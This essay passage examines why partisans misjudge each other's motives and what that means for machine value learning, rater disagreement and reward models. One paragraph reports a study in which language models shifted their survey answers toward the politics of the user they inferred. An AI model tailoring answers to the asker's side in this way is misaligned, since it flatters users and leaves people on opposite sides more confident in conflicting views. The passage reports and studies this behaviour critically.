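Some people make such accusations without a survey to prompt them. Puryear and colleagues collected about 5.9 million tweets by 5,806 politically active users and searched them for words such as "pedophile", "thief" and "murderer". These users applied such words to political targets a few dozen times in 2013 and more than 500 times every year from 2016 on. The counts don't show how many users believed what they wrote or whether any of the accusations were true, though the researchers say the accusations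 often had little or no basis.

Accepting embezzlement isn't a motive either, but someone who believes that a quarter of the other party sees nothing wrong with fraud can easily attribute that party's policies to greed.

### Telling people the real figures

Lees and Cikara came closest to testing whether a correction changes judgments of motive. They first showed that people who expected stronger dislike from the other party were more likely to agree that it was "purposefully obstructing" the process in the scenario. Then they asked 1,122 people to estimate how opponents had reacted, and told some of them the actual reactions. On a scale from 1 to 100, those people rated the other party's obstructiveness about 4.1 points lower than people who were only reminded of their own estimates, a small effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Also telling people how their own party had reacted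 to the same kind of act made little further difference.

The more someone had overestimated the other side's reaction, the more the correction lowered their obstruction rating, by about 0.27 points for each additional point of overestimation. Democrats rated Republicans as somewhat more obstructive than Republicans rated Democrats, but the correction's effect did not differ significantly between the parties.

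The researchers contacted participants again a week later, and 73% replied. They found no credible evidence of an effect on how obstructive people thought the other party was in general. Lees and Cikara warn that the follow-up probably had too few people to detect a small effect, and it also asked a broader question than the original one. The original effect was only four points, so it would not have had to shrink much to become undetectable.

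In their experiments, Puryear and colleagues told participants that a single opponent condemned six basic wrongs, and gave no statistics about the opposing party. The opponent was a man called Jeff with strong opposing views in the first experiment, and a potential teammate or online chat partner in later ones. The table shows some of the results. A higher dehumanization score means that a participant thought the opponent less rational or less self-controlled.

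| Participants | What the researchers measured | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | Dehumanization of the opponent | 3.83 | 3.06 |
| 174 | Asked for a different teammate | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| 810 | Asked for a different teammate | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| 600 | Dehumanization of the opponent | 4.13 | 2.99 |
| 326 | Estimated share of the opposing party that accepts basic wrongs | 15.4% | 8.5% |

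In the experiment with 810 people, participants who learned that the opponent condemned the six wrongs dehumanized him no more than other participants dehumanized a political ally. In the experiment with 600, hearing that an opponent enjoyed popular activities such as listening to music also reduced dehumanization, though less (a score of 3.30). In a pilot study, though, 80% of people said that such information wouldn't affect their opinion of someone.

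The people in the pilot study had a point. Participants already thought that only 15.4% of the other party did not condemn these acts, so meeting one more person who did should have changed their view of the whole party very little. If a participant had based that estimate on knowing ten opponents, one more who condemned the acts would have lowered it to 14.0%, but it fell to 8.5%. Perhaps the reminder made participants think carefully about their estimates for the first time. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. When the opponent condemned only one wrong instead of six, the estimate did not fall, although participants still dehumanized the party less.

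Puryear and colleagues did not test how long these effects lasted. They cite recent work in which the effects of correcting political misperceptions faded, and suggest that people might need repeated reminders. They also note that such corrections have worked in more than one country, but they expect their own to work only where people doubt their opponents' basic morality.

A correction might fade because whatever taught people the original belief is still influencing them. Testing this requires knowing what produces the belief, which comparing people at one moment may not reveal. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, therefore followed partisans through the 2020 presidential election. Partisans who post more about politics than others may feel more hated, for example, but someone who starts posting more won't necessarily come to feel more hated. The researchers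 found that relationships across people differed from those within the same person over time, so advice to post less could fail even if heavy posters have the most distorted view of the other side.

Some studies have corrected beliefs about the other side's support for violence. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a series of studies of Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The great majority of both groups opposed violence between them, but each group greatly underestimated the other's opposition. Jewish and Arab citizens who learned of the other group's opposition then opposed violence more strongly themselves. A person who expects an attack has a reason to support striking first, and she loses that reason if she learns that most of the other side doesn't want violence.

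These corrections all assume that opponents' answers are true. Suppose people guess that the other side's hostility is 60 out of 100, and the other side reports 30. If its real hostility is 35, telling people the reported figure brings them much closer to the truth. But if its real hostility is 50 and its members are understating it, the correction replaces an overestimate of 10 points with an underestimate of 20. Lees and Cikara acknowledge that people may have understated their reactions. The problem is worse for judgments of obstructiveness, because nobody measured how obstructive either party was. Their experiment shows that accurate information about dislike made people less suspicious, but not that it made their suspicions more accurate.

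### Making opponents seem less to blame

A person can also become less hostile without changing her mind about what her opponents want. Alam and Gill (2026) argue in *Partisan Animosity as Blame* that hostility between parties is a form of blame, which they define as a hostile attitude toward people whom one sees as thinking or behaving immorally. In their example, an observer sees a man interrupt a woman in conversation and may resent him because she assumes he thinks women deserve no respect. She then forgives him for the same interruption when she learns that he is deaf in one ear and hadn't realized the woman was speaking.

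Alam and Gill think that partisans blame each other mostly for beliefs and intentions rather than acts. One reason is that a voter sees very little of what the other party's tens of millions of members do, but a good deal of what some of them say online and in the news. Another is that people blame to protect their community, and before a feared policy exists they can only blame the intentions that would produce it. This would help explain why motive attributions are so resistant to evidence, since a voter who resents her opponents for an intention can't be reassured by the fact that they haven't acted on it yet.

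Their account suggests several ways to reduce blame. One could show that the opponent didn't hold the offensive belief, as Puryear's researchers did with Jeff, or that he had a good reason for what he did. One could also accept that he holds the belief and explain how he came to hold it. Alam and Gill (2024) tested this last approach in four experiments in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*. Participants read how one political opponent's life had led him to his views. They also read that everyone's experiences shape their politics and that future experiences could change opponents.

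In the first two experiments, both Democrats and Republicans felt less cold toward the other party afterwards. The later two measured particular emotions, and the parties responded differently. Democrats felt more compassion for Republicans, while Republicans felt less anger, disgust, disapproval and contempt for Democrats, but no more compassion. The same change in thermometer ratings can therefore reflect different changes in emotion.

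Unlike a correction, this treatment can work even if the opponent is no better than people think. A Democrat might still believe that a Republican wants to cut health care for the poor, but feel less hostile toward him because she understands why. She is more forgiving, but her judgment of his motive is no more or less accurate than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether he wants what she thinks he wants. Treatments based on conversation could also reduce hostility with or without making people's beliefs more accurate. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* reports that contact between the two sides of Britain's vote to leave the European Union reduced hostility in the short term. The researchers had also asked participants how they thought the other side saw them, because contact could work by correcting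 those beliefs as well as by making people feel warmer.

### Where suspicion is justified

Some of partisans' suspicion is warranted. Moore-Berg and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans do dislike and dehumanize each other, though less than each side thinks. About half of the students who gave money in the harm game chose to take some from NPD supporters. In the American surveys, at least 70% of each party exaggerated the other's hostility, so up to 30% judged it correctly or underestimated it.

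*Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, a Danish study of Muslims and non-Muslims, found some evidence that hostility on each side feeds hostility on the other. However, the most common response to each question about violent intentions was the lowest on the scale. Someone who thought that most people on the other side wanted violence would be wrong, but assuming that nobody did, and taking no precautions, might be a more dangerous mistake.

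Surveys of ordinary voters are also weak evidence about their leaders. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* describes strong evidence that both Democrats and Republicans value democratic principles, but argues that members of each party may believe their opponents don't, probably in part because of how politicians behave. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, Americans of all political views overwhelmingly supported democratic norms and rejected political violence. The one notable difference between the parties was that strong Republicans were more likely to put party loyalty above the Constitution in contested elections, and support for doing so grew over the course of the survey.

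The same researchers were alarmed by recent antidemocratic behavior among American politicians, and warned that leaders don't need public support to undermine democracy. So a poll of one party's voters can't refute someone in the other party who distrusts its leaders. For example, if one in ten members of a party is hostile to democracy and hostile members are three times as likely as others to become leaders, a quarter of its leaders will be hostile. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence about the leaders themselves. A question about what motivates a "party", like the one Waytz and colleagues asked, may therefore have one right answer for its leaders and another for its voters.

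Even a correct figure for voters can mislead about a particular one. Suppose a woman thinks that half of the other party's supporters would like to see people like her harmed, and learns that the true figure is 20%. She should use the lower figure for a stranger. Then a neighbor from that party shares a post calling for people like her to lose their jobs. If a hostile person would share it with probability 0.5, and anyone else with probability 0.05, the chance that the neighbor is hostile is

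$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.71$$

Without the correction she would have put it at 0.91. She was right to revise her opinion of the party, but she would still be right to be wary of the neighbor. Likewise, a survey showing that most of Jesse Helms's colleagues were indifferent to disabled people would not have made Joe Biden right about Helms, who had adopted a disabled boy.

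## What disagreement about motives means for machines that learn human values

Joe Biden heard Jesse Helms argue against a bill and had to guess what Helms wanted. Some computer scientists hope to give machines a similar task, called value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behavior, judgments or statements so that it can help them without being told every wish. But two researchers have proved that behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants, even to a machine that studies far more of a senator's votes than any colleague does.

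### One vote and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided a person into two parts. The reward function, $R$, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, $p$, turns those wants into behavior, and contains all of the person's skill, habits, biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ stands for the behavior, then

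$$p(R) = \pi$$

A machine that is given only $\pi$ has to infer both $p$ and $R$. Suppose it observes the legislator voting against the spending bill. The table shows three combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it that would each lead to that vote.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her vote | How a machine would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both votes are worth 0) | Votes no whatever she wants | No | It has no reason to do anything |
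| To vote no (no is worth 1, yes is worth 0) | Always takes the option worth most | No | Make sure she votes no |
| To avoid voting no (no is worth −1, yes is worth 0) | Always takes the option worth least | No | Get her to vote yes |

All three explanations are absurd, but they fit the vote perfectly, and explanations of the same kind would fit her whole career. The second, for instance, assigns a 1 to whatever she did in each situation and a 0 to everything else. Her behavior is compatible with every possible goal, because her planner might ignore her goals and produce that behavior regardless.

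In the earlier example, a legislator's vote against a road in her own district helped observers tell thrift from spite because they had already assumed how thrifty and spiteful legislators choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine has no such assumption, but they tell it what the person would do in every possible situation. It could predict her behavior perfectly without being able to determine what she wanted.

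The softmax rule that Baker and colleagues used has the same problem. Changing the sign of both the rationality parameter $\beta$ and the values $V_g(a)$ leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who tends to choose what she wants behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and tends to choose what she doesn't want. Inverse planning avoids this problem by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, an assumption that no observation of the person could establish.

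A person can lose a lot when a machine guesses her values wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss by regret, the value she misses out on because the machine did not do what was best for her. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function would make its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Her behavior rules out no reward function, so that one could be hers.

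### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behavior, so a split into the two can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior alone. Each of the three absurd splits consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so they are among the shortest.

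A sensible split between a person's values and biases probably takes more code. With the anchoring bias, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A sensible account of a person has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account needs a great deal of this detail, but they present this as a conjecture.

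They do prove that every sensible split has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and gets everything wrong. Favoring simpler splits therefore doesn't let us distinguish a legislator who wants less debt from one who wants more and always blunders. Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a strange language in which the sensible split was shortest, but they would already have to know which split was sensible.

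Mirror images can arise in ordinary life too, as in an example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has decided from his confident play that he does hold them. In this hand, anything she gains under one motive is an equal loss under the other. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would probably settle the question, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that such an inference already relies on many assumptions.

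### The reply that people share assumptions

People judge each other's wishes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, which the two call normative assumptions, that they did not learn from observation. If so, researchers could give these assumptions to a machine, which could then infer people's wishes from their behavior.

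In *Normative assumptions*, a later post on the problem, Armstrong illustrates the effect of such assumptions. Suppose that people pay more for a product after hearing a high random number. Nearly everyone calls this a bias, not a preference for prices close to random numbers. Now suppose that people pay more because the seller complimented them and less because he insulted them, in an exchange broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call this perfectly rational. The change in spending might be the same in both cases, but we assume that people care about insults and not about random numbers.

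A reader objected that the proof dealt with abstract pairs of planners and rewards, and did not show that simplicity fails for a physical person. In reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) argued that a person's preferences are an interpretation of her, not a fact about the world. They feel like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in the same way, using evolved empathy. A machine without that empathy could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational.

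The reply works only if observers agree in the cases that the machine has to judge. They mostly agree about aliens in mazes and students at food trucks, but much less about the motives of political opponents. Still, the Democrat and the Republican who disagree about the legislator would both reject all three explanations in the table, and they agree that she roughly pursues what she wants. These shared assumptions rule out the absurd splits, but they don't settle whether her motive is thrift or spite.

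That choice matters as much as the choice between a sensible split and its mirror image, because it determines whether the machine concludes that she wishes the patients well or ill. A machine that took its assumptions from her opponents could wrongly conclude that she wishes them ill, and one that took them from her allies could wrongly conclude that a spiteful legislator wishes them well.

Armstrong and Mindermann list evidence that such judgments vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann use these findings to show that a sensible split contains information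 about the person who makes it. The findings also make it harder to decide whose assumptions a machine should have.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some of a person's values from that person's other values. Someone who wants her child to be healthy, and believes that dirty water causes disease, will probably want clean water. This could help a machine that had seen only a few of a person's choices. But the machine would need to start from the right values, because if it began by wrongly attributing spite to someone, it would infer more spite.

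### When the mix of raters decides the answer

In practice, developers often supply human assumptions by paying people to label examples. Suppose they show raters the vote of a Republican legislator and ask whether it was hostile. Say that 80% of Democratic raters call it hostile, and 20% of Republican raters do. If $s$ is the share of raters who are Democrats, the share of all raters who call it hostile is

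$$h = 0.8\,s + 0.2\,(1 - s)$$

If 60% of the raters are Democrats, $h$ is 56% and the majority label is "hostile". If 40% are Democrats, $h$ is 44% and the label is "not hostile". The label changes only because the mix of raters changes, since the legislator's action and each rater's judgment are the same in both cases.

Suppose a Democratic legislator casts an equivalent vote, and the two parties' raters swap their rates of calling it hostile. The pool with 60% Democrats would then call the vote hostile only 44% of the time. A machine trained on that pool's majority labels would learn that Republicans act out of hostility and Democrats don't, even though raters of both parties were equally partisan. A machine trained on the other pool's labels would learn the opposite.

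Developers also rarely have many people label each example. If they drew five raters at random from the first pool, a majority would call the Republican's vote hostile about 61% of the time, so two identical votes could easily get different labels.

These numbers are invented, but *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) found a strong association between real raters' politics and their labels. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent labeled each of 3,750 comments on YouTube news videos about LGBTQ+ issues as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. All three chose different labels for 11.3% of the comments, and the researchers left those out when they trained a model on majority labels. Leaving out such comments is common practice, but it removes some of the most disputed examples. When the Republican and the Democrat disagreed and the independent agreed with one of them,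 that label became the majority label.

High overall agreement can hide such disputes. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), researchers had people label posts about American elections. Raters agreed on whether a post was hate speech 91% of the time on average, but kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged only 0.32. These figures imply that raters would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance, presumably because they called few posts hateful. Raters further to the right were somewhat more likely to call a post hate speech. A developer who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that people shared the assumptions a machine needed.

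### Four ways to handle the disagreement

Researchers who study disagreement among raters often distinguish two approaches, which *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) compares. Weak perspectivism assumes that each question has a correct answer and that some raters come closer to it than others, so it combines their ratings into one label. It suits questions such as whether a bill passed. Strong perspectivism assumes that several answers can be valid and keeps them all, which suits questions such as whether a photograph is appealing. Using weak perspectivism on a matter of opinion hides real disagreement and favors whichever group has the most raters. Using strong perspectivism on a matter of fact can treat plain mistakes as points of view.

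Motives fit neither approach well. Unless Armstrong is right that preferences are only interpretations, there is a true answer to why the legislator voted no, and the people who call her kind and those who call her spiteful can't both be right. But developers can't give more weight to the accurate raters, because nobody can check the ratings against her actual motives. The table shows what four methods would do with the Republican legislator's vote.

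| Method | With 60% Democratic raters | With 40% Democratic raters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hostile | Not hostile | The mix of raters decides, and the minority's view disappears |
| One model per party | Hostile for Democrats, not for Republicans | The same | Each side hears its own opinion, and dissenters within it disappear |
| Keep the whole distribution, by party | 80% and 20% | The same | Somebody still has to decide what to do |
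| Believe the legislator's own account | Not hostile, if she says so | The same | Sincere and insincere people give the same answer |

Building one model per party removes the effect of the mix of raters, but one Republican in five in the example agrees with most Democrats. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns that a person's group doesn't uniformly predict how that person will label things. Developers could instead build a model for each rater. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models are better at predicting people whose opinions are popular, and that having more labels from a person did not significantly improve the predictions. The model built for a Republican who thinks his own party's legislator is spiteful might therefore reflect other people's views instead of his.

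Language models, the systems behind chatbots, may already adjust to the user's side without anyone building a separate model for each party. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers asked several models survey questions and varied how they described the person asking. Every model's answers became less like those of Democrats, almost step by step, as the description moved from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican. If models do the same with questions about motives, a Democrat and a Republican could each ask why the legislator voted no and come away more certain of opposite answers.

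Of the four methods, keeping the whole distribution represents the disagreement most faithfully, but it's easy to misread. If 56% of raters call the vote hostile, that figure describes the raters, not the probability that the vote was hostile, and it would be 44% in the other pool. Recording how each party answered solves that problem. But a moderator still has to decide whether to remove a post, and the distribution doesn't determine what she should do.

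Often the choice happens during training, where few people see it. Many developers train language models with a reward model, a separate program that scores possible replies after learning from people's comparisons of them. A common version assumes that the chance of people preferring one reply to another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If 56% of raters prefer the reply that calls the vote hostile, that reply scores 0.24 higher than its rival. The reward model has preserved the disagreement as a narrow margin. But a language model that always gave the higher-scoring reply would call the vote hostile every time, and with the other pool it would never do so.

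Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven publicly available reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups better. The correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67 for all groups and 0.83 for groups defined by political party. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. Elle also prompted the models to favor a particular group's preferences, and found no evidence that this removed their biases. Developers who want a reward model for each group may therefore have to train separate ones.

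The legislator knows things about herself that no rater does, but many people would claim a decent motive whether or not they had one. Suppose a thrifty legislator would say she was thrifty with probability 0.95, and a spiteful one would say the same with probability 0.8. An observer who thinks the two equally likely should raise the probability of thrift only from 50% to 54% when she says it. Armstrong considers training a machine to spot lies using statements that people have labeled as true or false. He objects that the labels are also human statements, so if other people supply them, the machine learns those people's biases about the speaker. If her opponents supplied the labels, they would bring back the disagreement that her own account was supposed to avoid.

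### Language models as judges of hostility

Replacing human raters with language models wouldn't provide a neutral standard either. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) studied posts from seven influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway opinion on social media. Three experts judged which of 102 items crossed from divisive to hateful. They flagged 30, 34 and 42 items, and agreement between pairs of experts (kappa) ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. The better language models disagreed with any one expert about as much as the experts disagreed with each other. The recent Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged only about a fifth of the items that at least two experts had flagged. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well with the expert who had flagged the fewest (kappa 0.71) but not with the other two. The experts and models were judging what posts contained, and judging why someone wrote them would probably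 be harder.

Pofcher and colleagues found that language models without special training agreed more with liberal raters than with others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human raters of online content. In most comparisons, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This held for models from both Meta and Alibaba, so one company's training choices probably don't explain it.

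### Language models as partisans

If one model can't represent everyone's views, researchers might have it imitate members of each party. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested whether such personas reproduce how the parties see each other. They were concerned that a model told to answer as a Republican might answer as Democrats imagine Republicans would.

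To simulate real people more closely, the researchers had models write about 40,000 long life stories by answering open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Models then answered surveys as the people in the stories, and the researchers compared the results with three gaps that earlier surveys had found among real partisans. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's members rate their own party's character and how its opponents rate it. The subversion gap is the difference between how willing opponents think a party's members are to undermine democracy and how willing the members think they are. The meta-perception gap, from the survey by Moore-Berg and colleagues, is the difference between how partisans rate their opponents and how those opponents think they are rated.

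The table shows the researchers' figures for Republicans. Mixtral, an openly available model, used the long life stories. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, used another method, first writing expert-style reflections on each persona.

| Gap | Real people | Mixtral with life stories | GPT-4o with reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| Subversion | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Meta-perception | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.41 |

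GPT-4o came closest on hostility, but its personas were too similar. The spread of individual answers, calculated by dividing each gap by its effect size, was 0.40 for GPT-4o's Republicans and 0.71 for real ones. GPT-4o also rarely gave extreme answers. A developer who used these personas as raters would lose much of the variety within each party, including some of the dissenters who make up 20% of each side in the invented example.

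Simpler methods did much worse on meta-perception. When Kang and colleagues gave two models only a short list of characteristics such as age, income and party, Llama 3.1 produced a gap of −0.77, as if partisans underestimated their opponents' hostility, and Qwen2.5 produced a gap of 4.50, almost four times the real one. With long life stories, the two models produced gaps of 1.01 and 1.06. In general, the personas matched real Republicans less well than real Democrats.

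With enough effort from researchers, personas can roughly reproduce some of the misperceptions that partisans have of each other. This is useful to social scientists planning surveys, but it both helps and hinders value learning, because a faithful imitation of a partisan includes the partisan's mistakes about the other party. Kang and colleagues measured ratings of character and expectations about behavior, so their results don't show whether personas attribute love and hate as people do.

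### Talking to a model of the other party

People can also talk to a model that imitates a political opponent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute talk about immigration with an opponent, either a human or a chatbot, and a period spent contemplating their own death. On average, they found talking to the human as unpleasant as contemplating death for 9.65 minutes, and talking to the chatbot as unpleasant as doing so for 5.06 minutes.

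In the second study, 500 people talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot that represented a typical member of the other party. Afterwards they felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party on a 100-point thermometer and guessed its members' attitudes more accurately. The study had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the later experiments. In one of those experiments, 679 Democrats talked with a Republican chatbot, argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders. The first group rated Republicans 29 out of 100, and the other two groups rated them 17. In another, 67% of people who had talked with a chatbot from the other party chose talking with a real opponent over contemplating death, compared with 61% of a control group.

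The warmth mostly faded, as the effects of other corrections have. Among 1,104 Democrats in the last study, it was 9.8 points higher than in the control group just after the conversation, but about one point higher a week later, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers combined this follow-up with that of the earlier experiment and found a small lasting effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

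The chatbots were also more extreme than the people they represented. On a five-point scale of concern for the environment when shopping, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and their chatbot 3.08, while real Democrats averaged 4.15 and their chatbot 4.58. Democrats still learned something about Republicans, because their initial beliefs were even less accurate than the chatbot. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that an imperfect guide can help as long as it is more accurate than the learner.

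That explanation doesn't fit the Republicans so well. Their average guess about Democrats was off by 0.24 standard deviations and the Democratic chatbot was off by 0.56, yet the Republicans also became more accurate. Individual guesses can be far off in both directions even when their average is close to the truth, so the chatbot may have helped those who were furthest off. But a Democrat who already knew what Republicans think about green products could end up with a less accurate view.

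The researchers could check all this because they had asked real partisans the same questions. Those questions covered attitudes to the environment, but not the reasons for them. If a chatbot told a Democrat that Republicans oppose a regulation because they care about miners' jobs, the only similar check would be Republicans' own account of their motives. A more extreme chatbot might also give a more hostile account than real Republicans would, and a Democrat who had never met a Republican might believe it.

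### Whether a machine needs opponents' opinions

Value learning may be in better shape than the argument so far suggests, because a machine that is supposed to help Republicans can ask Republicans what they want. It has no obvious need for Democrats' theories about them. Puryear and colleagues found that such theories can be wrong even about basic morals, so a machine that learned each party's morals from the other would start with a false picture of both.

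People also have more reason to be honest with a machine that learns their values than with a rival. A legislator who claims a false motive in a speech may lose nothing, but someone who tells an assistant she wants to save money when she wants revenge will get help with the wrong thing. This incentive weakens when the machine has to divide something between people. If it allocates a hospital budget among towns, each town has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and the towns may be right to suspect each other of exaggerating.

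Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to people's reports of their own motives, because saying "I want thrift" is also behavior. A person who wants thrift would say it, and so would a person who wants debt and always says the opposite. A machine has to assume that people usually mean roughly what they say about their own wishes. Democrats and Republicans may well share that assumption, at least for everyday matters, unlike a view about which party is hateful. They share it less in politics, where participants in the studies by Reeder and colleagues tended to doubt that their opponents knew their own motives.

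A machine could also learn which acts people accept without learning why people commit them. Democrats and Republicans who suspect each other's motives still mostly agree that embezzlement is wrong. Sirotkina notes that raters agree much more about what a picture contains than about what it means. For many purposes, a machine needs only a rule against taking public money, regardless of motive.

This has limits, because many rules mention intention. Whether a statement is a threat or a lie depends partly on what the speaker meant. People can also disagree about the act itself, as viewers of one protest video did about whether people had blocked a door. A machine that moderates political posts, or warns a negotiator about bad faith, has to judge motives. Its developers could ask raters what they believe about an act's effects as well as why they think someone did it. For the two observers of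 the five laws, recording these beliefs along with their verdicts on the party would show that they disagreed about the law's effects, which someone might be able to check.
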